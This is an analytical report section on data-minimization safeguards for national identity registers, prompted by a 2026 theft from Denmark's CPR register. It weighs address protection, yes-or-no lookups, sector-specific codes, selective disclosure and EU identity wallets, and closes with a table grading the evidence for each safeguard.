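Danes can ask the register to hide their names and addresses from private companies. Det Centrale Personregister found that the September thief did not get the names and addresses of people who had made this request. The thief used the same program and account for everybody, so the difference came from what the register returned. This is strong evidence that withholding data at the source works even after other controls have failed.

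The evidence is weaker on several related questions. The register's announcement covers only names and addresses, not CPR numbers. If the register responded differently to a protected person's number than to a number that belonged to nobody, the program would still have learned which numbers were real.

The protection also depended on whose account the thief used. Credit rating agencies are allowed to receive protected names and addresses, but not to pass them on. A thief with a credit agency's login could have collected the addresses of the people most afraid of being found.

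Comparing fraud rates between Danes who ask for protection and those who don't can't show whether protection prevents fraud, because the two groups differ, and many who ask for it are probably more careful with their data. The Danes born in 1977, whom the thief missed by mistake, make a better comparison group because people don't choose their birth year.

Address protection also has to be in place before the data is stolen. On October 26, the Danish civil protection agency published advice for people who need extra security after a leak, such as those who have been harassed before (B.T., *Ny guide skal beskytte kendte og sårbare borgere mod datalæk*, 2026). People who request protection now can hide their address from future thieves, but the copy stolen in September will still show where they live unless they move.

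The theft also supports withholding some details about everyone. Jyllands-Posten reports that the CPR also records details such as guardianship and membership of the national church. Mikkel Leihardt, a department head at the ministry, said the thief mainly got names and addresses (B.T.'s *CPR-læk blev opdaget på grund af dyr faktura* (2026)) and did not access other information in the register. A company doesn't need to know a customer's church membership to send a bill, so this limit has almost no drawback.

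Hiding everyone's address by default would have greater drawbacks. Companies would have to ask customers for a new address whenever they moved, and debtors would have less reason to answer. Egelund defends the present system by arguing that society benefits when some information is fairly easy to exchange, and that argument is strongest here.

### Fewer copies, kept for less time

The simplest safeguard is not to copy the data. The DOGE team's copy of Numident illustrates the risk, but nobody has shown that it was stolen. The IDScan breach is better evidence because thieves took the scans, and at least one was more than a year old when they put it up for sale.

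Deletion dates limit how much data a thief can take. The Danish theft took about 8.75 million records in a country of just over six million people, so at least 2.7 million of them, nearly a third, belonged to people who had died or moved abroad. The register has good reasons to keep those records, such as research and inheritance, but a company would usually need only a note that the customer has died or emigrated. The register could therefore keep the full records and send companies only the note.

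Deletion can also destroy evidence. India's Supreme Court set a six-month limit on keeping Aadhaar's logs. Under the same limit, the Social Security Administration's access logs from March 2025 would have expired in September, before the agency began reviewing the DOGE team's conduct in October. Logs of where residents have been and logs of which officials looked at their records need different deletion dates. Where one log records both, the agency could move old entries to an archive that only auditors can open.

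### Yes-or-no answers

An organization that already has a person's details often only needs to check whether they are correct. The US service eCBSV does this check for banks, while the Danish register returned a name and address to anyone who submitted a valid number.

The September program tried about 14 million numbers over 45,700 possible birth dates, or roughly 300 per date. If the register had answered only "yes" or "no", the thief would have needed to get each person's name and birth date from somewhere else, then guess an average of about 150 times to find the right number. For 8.75 million people, that is 1.3 billion lookups, which would take more than two and a half years at the September program's pace.

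A single victim would get much less protection, because 150 guesses take about ten seconds. The service therefore has to limit wrong answers about each person. With a limit of five, a thief would succeed against about one person in 60. But anyone could then lock a stranger's record on purpose. Requiring the person to approve each check on their phone would avoid that, but it would exclude people without a suitable phone.

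A yes-or-no service can't replace every lookup. A pension fund that has lost touch with a member needs the new address, which is why Denmark has subscriptions. Short answers also don't help someone whose record is wrong. SAVE returns little data to the states, but it has still led counties to remove citizens from the voter rolls.

### A separate number for each sector

When separate databases use the same ID number, anyone who has the files can link them, even if they were never meant to be combined. The Danish theft made this risk worse. Outsiders used to have difficulty identifying the patients in a leaked clinic list that contained only CPR numbers and diagnoses, but whoever has the September file can match most of them to names and addresses.

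A state can prevent this by giving each sector its own version of the number. It feeds the base number, the name of the sector and a secret key into a one-way function, which produces a code that nobody can turn back:

code = H(secret key, CPR number, "health")

A person's code at the tax office looks unrelated to their code in another sector because the sector name used to compute it is different. Austria introduced such codes in its 2004 e-government law. The calculation also needs a secret key, because there are only about 457 million combinations of birth date and four-digit ending. Without the key, a computer testing a billion combinations a second could try them all in half a second and match each code to its CPR number.

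No breach has tested sector codes, which give each person a different ID number in each sector, so the evidence for them is mostly reasoning. The dissenting judge in India's Aadhaar case and the United Nations guidelines both warned about profiling through a shared number, but neither measured how much sector codes would help. Language models have probably reduced the benefit, because they are good at matching files on names and addresses alone. Sector codes work best on files that hold little else about each person.

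The codes also make lawful matching slower, because two offices that need to compare records must ask the body that holds the key to convert them. The delay is useful because it gives that body a chance to ask what the match is for and keep a record of every answer.

### No central copy of faces and fingerprints

A state can store fingerprint or face data only on the holder's card or phone and delete its own copy. Mauritius did this with fingerprints after its Supreme Court ruled against central storage in 2015.

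The theft of 5.6 million people's fingerprints from the US Office of Personnel Management in the same year supports that ruling, although no fraud using those prints is known. The documented frauds took place in India and used fingerprints from land deeds. Deleting the central Aadhaar database would not have stopped them, so the evidence for this safeguard is mixed.

The case for data minimization is stronger than it was in 2015 because researchers can now use AI to rebuild faces and fingerprints from stored templates. A thief who copied the CPR still had to find a picture of each victim, a step that a register with photos would have removed.

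Storing fingerprints only on people's cards prevents deduplication, because no office can search the prints to find people who have enrolled twice. This matters more where double enrolment is common, but governments often don't know how common it is. Taiwan's government had no statistics on false applications when it defended fingerprinting everyone.

### Proving one fact: an age check

Selective disclosure lets people prove one fact from a document without sharing a copy of it. For example, a customer buying wine from an online shop that must refuse anyone under 18 can prove she is old enough without sending a copy of her ID.

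1. The state lists the facts about Anna separately, including her name, her birth date, her address and "over 18: yes". It adds a different long random number to each fact and runs each pair through a one-way function, which gives one code per fact.
2. The state signs the list of codes digitally and sends it to Anna's phone, along with the facts and the random numbers.
3. The shop asks for one fact. Anna approves, and her phone sends the signed list, the words "over 18: yes" and the random number that belongs to them.
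4. The shop runs those words and that number through the same function, checks that the result is on the list, and checks the state's signature.
5. The shop's website sends a fresh challenge. The phone answers it with a secret key that never leaves the device, which shows that nobody has simply copied the list.

The shop learns that the buyer is over 18 but learns nothing from the remaining codes. Without the random numbers, the shop could find the buyer's birth date by running all 45,700 possible dates through the function and checking which result was on the list.

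Two shops could still compare the signed lists they received and notice that they had served the same person. To prevent this, the state can issue many versions of the list with new random numbers, and the phone can use each version once. The state could still recognize its own signature if a shop passed it on. A zero-knowledge proof would prevent this by convincing the shop that a valid signature exists without showing it. These safeguards do not stop a teenager from using a parent's unlocked phone.

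The IDScan breach is the best case supporting data minimization. A marijuana dispensary only needs to know that a customer is old enough, but one in Las Vegas scanned a customer's full license, and the scan ended up on sale. If the dispensary had used an age proof, there would have been nothing worth stealing. A car rental company needs more than proof of age because it has to know whom to pursue if a car goes missing. The breach shows the harm of collecting too much, but no breach has yet shown how a system that collects only one fact would fare.

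AI raises the value of digitally signed proofs more than that of most other safeguards. An image model can draw a convincing license, but it can't produce the state's digital signature, so edited photos of documents would fail wherever organizations required a signed proof.

### The EU's digital identity wallets

The European Union is making the largest attempt to bring selective disclosure into everyday use. A 2024 regulation requires every member state to offer its residents a digital identity wallet, an app that holds signed facts about its owner. Using the wallet is voluntary, but it must support selective disclosure, and companies must register and declare what data they intend to request.

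The EU regulation's deadline for the wallets is around the end of 2026, only weeks away. Banks, phone companies and other services that must strictly verify customers' identities have about another year to start accepting them. So no wallet built to the EU standard has been in wide use long enough to show whether it reduces fraud or the size of breaches.

In November 2025, the Commission also proposed a wallet for companies. The proposal builds on the framework for personal wallets, according to Rådet for Den Europæiske Union's *Forslag til Europa-Parlamentets og Rådets forordning om oprettelse af europæiske virksomhedstegnebøger* (2026), a note from the Council's secretariat. National governments were still settling their position on it in June 2026. A company wallet could eventually replace the kind of password that let the thief use Pays's account, though a former employee's access would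 still need closing.

Wallets could also encourage more identity checks. A website that never asked for identification may start if asking becomes easy, and users tired of prompts may approve requests for their whole record. The registration rule helps only if regulators punish companies that ask for too much. People without smartphones will also need another way to prove their age, and if they have to use a photocopied passport, they will still reveal more than their age.

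### Fraud that only joined files reveal

A narrower query would often catch the same fraud as sharing a whole database, despite governments' objection that minimization protects fraudsters as well as honest people. Suppose a welfare office wants to find which of its 300,000 claimants have undeclared wages, and the tax office has files on five million people. Copying the tax file would give the welfare office records on 4.7 million people who claim nothing. It could instead ask the tax office whether each claimant earned more than the limit last month, and receive 300,000 yes-or-no answers.

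France's Senate proposed a similar compromise, a "weak link" between fingerprints and names, but the Assemblée nationale wanted to identify impostors as well as detect them.

This approach works only when investigators know what they are looking for, so they can't search joined files for patterns nobody has thought of, which the Dutch SyRI system allowed. It also fails for deduplication, which requires comparing each applicant with everyone already enrolled. A government that wants to avoid these losses should have to show how much fraud it expects to find.

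### Small offices with weak security

Splitting a register among many offices can leave it less secure. Suppose a central register of six million people has a 2% chance of a complete breach each year, and each of 98 municipal registers, with fewer security staff, has a 10% chance. The figures are invented, except that Denmark does have 98 municipalities.

| Design | Records lost in an average year | Chance of at least one breach a year | Most records one breach can expose |
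|---|---|---|---|
| One central register | 120,000 | 2% | 6 million |
| 98 municipal registers | 600,000 | Over 99.9% | About 61,000 on average |

The municipal design loses five times as many records in an average year but almost never loses all of them at once. That advantage holds only if the breaches are independent. The attacker in Mexico used the same AI tools against nine government bodies in about seven weeks, and municipalities that buy the same software share its flaws. AI therefore weakens the argument for spreading records across municipalities as a defense against outside thieves.

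The objection is sound for threats from outsiders, but it applies only to scattering the data, which most of the safeguards above don't require. A single well-defended register can return yes-or-no answers, hide addresses and block bulk searches. Separate registers protect better against the state itself. The DOGE team could request a copy of Numident from a single agency, and would have had a harder time if 50 states had each held their own part.

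### Data that has already leaked

No safeguard can take back the September copy of the CPR, but minimization still protects children born since then, people's new addresses and the details that the thief did not get. For everything else, the remedy is to stop accepting an identifier as proof of identity, which makes the stolen data less useful.

Danes often give their CPR number to identify themselves when they phone the doctor or collect prescription medicine. Laila Reenberg, head of the civil protection agency, said that the number should no longer authorize a purchase or the release of sensitive information, and that most systems already require a second proof, such as MitID (B.T.).

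The support for this change is strong, though it rests more on arithmetic than on a trial. Once every impostor has the stolen file, a pharmacy can learn almost nothing about who is calling from a correct CPR number. AI makes the change more urgent because software that can hold a phone conversation could try the same stolen details on thousands of pharmacies and clinics.

A MitID login that replaces the CPR number as proof of identity has to be harder to steal than the number. According to Den europæiske e-justice-portal's *Mit e-justice-område*, a person can register for MitID in the app with a CPR number and a passport or ID card. If a thief already has the number, the login's security depends on the document check, which a forged or stolen document could undermine. A pharmacy that stops accepting the number also needs a way to serve people without MitID, such as some elderly patients,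 at the counter.

### The safeguards compared

The grades in the table reflect how directly a real case tests each safeguard.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Supporting case | Strength of evidence | Does AI raise its value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caps and alerts on lookups | One account copies a whole register | Denmark, September and November 2026; Estonia, 2021 | Moderate for alerts; caps rest on arithmetic | Yes, because AI can write the copying program, but caps on single accounts weaken if agents steal many |
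| Lookups only of people named in advance | A company's account searches for strangers | Denmark, where the rule existed on paper | Strong that self-checks failed; no test of an enforced list | Yes, for the same reason |
| Withholding names, addresses and other details | A search returns more than the user needs | Protected Danes in the September theft | Strong on exposure; none on later fraud | Yes, because AI makes each exposed detail cheaper to exploit |
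| Fewer copies and deletion dates | Thieves find forgotten or outdated data | IDScan; Danish records of the dead and emigrated | Moderate | Yes, especially for loose files that software can now sort |
| Yes-or-no answers | A lookup reveals a stranger's record | Denmark, compared with eCBSV | Moderate, mostly arithmetic | Yes, if the service also limits guessing |
| A separate number for each sector | Leaked or pooled files join easily | Denmark's shared CPR number | Weak | No, AI lowers it wherever files also hold names or addresses |
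| No central biometric copy | One theft exposes faces or fingerprints that nobody can replace | US Office of Personnel Management, 2015; Mauritius | Mixed | Yes, because AI can rebuild faces and fingerprints from templates |
| Selective disclosure | Businesses collect whole documents to check one fact | IDScan | Moderate on the harm; no test of the remedy yet | Yes, because AI can fake a document's image but not the state's signature |
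| Not accepting identifiers as proof | Stolen data lets impostors pass checks | Denmark, after the September theft | Strong, from arithmetic; no measured drop in fraud yet | Yes, because AI makes impersonation cheap to attempt |
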